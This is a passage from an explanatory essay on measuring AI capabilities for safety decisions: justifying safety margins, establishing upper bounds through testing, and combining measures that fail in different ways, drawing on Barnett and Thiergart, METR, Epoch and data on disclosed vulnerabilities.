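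A margin works only if a weaker, precursor ability appears first and the gap before the dangerous one is large enough to notice. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that nobody can predict the size of this gap, or be sure that it exists, because both abilities might emerge together from a common cause. They want regulators to require developers to publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They acknowledge that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so the rule would stop a good deal of work immediately. A regulator who finds that too strict could still require developers to list their assumptions, so that others could see where a safety argument relies on unsupported ones.

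**Upper bounds** on capability matter most for safety decisions and are the hardest to get. If a model fails all of 60 independent attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 5%, but only with the harness and budget tested. Barnett and Thiergart allow that testers might justify a stronger conclusion about misuse by giving themselves more access than any attacker will have, for example to a version without safety training that they can train further. If testers fail even then, that is good evidence that people limited to the public product would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart see no way yet to justify the same conclusion about a model acting on its own, since it might find a method that no tester thought of.

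An upper bound also requires tasks that the best systems fail. Lee points out that METR had trouble setting an upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

A **portfolio of measures** can show what a single measure misses, provided that the measures fail in different ways. Costa identifies 16 directions for measurement, from the cost of reaching a given score to field experiments at work, and concludes that none can replace the others. But so many of the results in his record come from METR that, by a standard measure of concentration, they are equivalent to results from only 1.85 equally represented sources. Adding five more automatically scored benchmarks would add little information.

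Averaging the measures would also lose their main benefit. The two models at the top of Epoch's index both failed to meet its standard for an employee, and that disagreement is more informative than an average of the two results. Evidence from outside the laboratory is especially valuable here. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The count doesn't show which model found which flaw, and some organisations may have searched harder because of the publicity. But its sources of error have little in common with those of a timed task suite, so combining the two gives stronger evidence than pairing either with another measure of the same kind.
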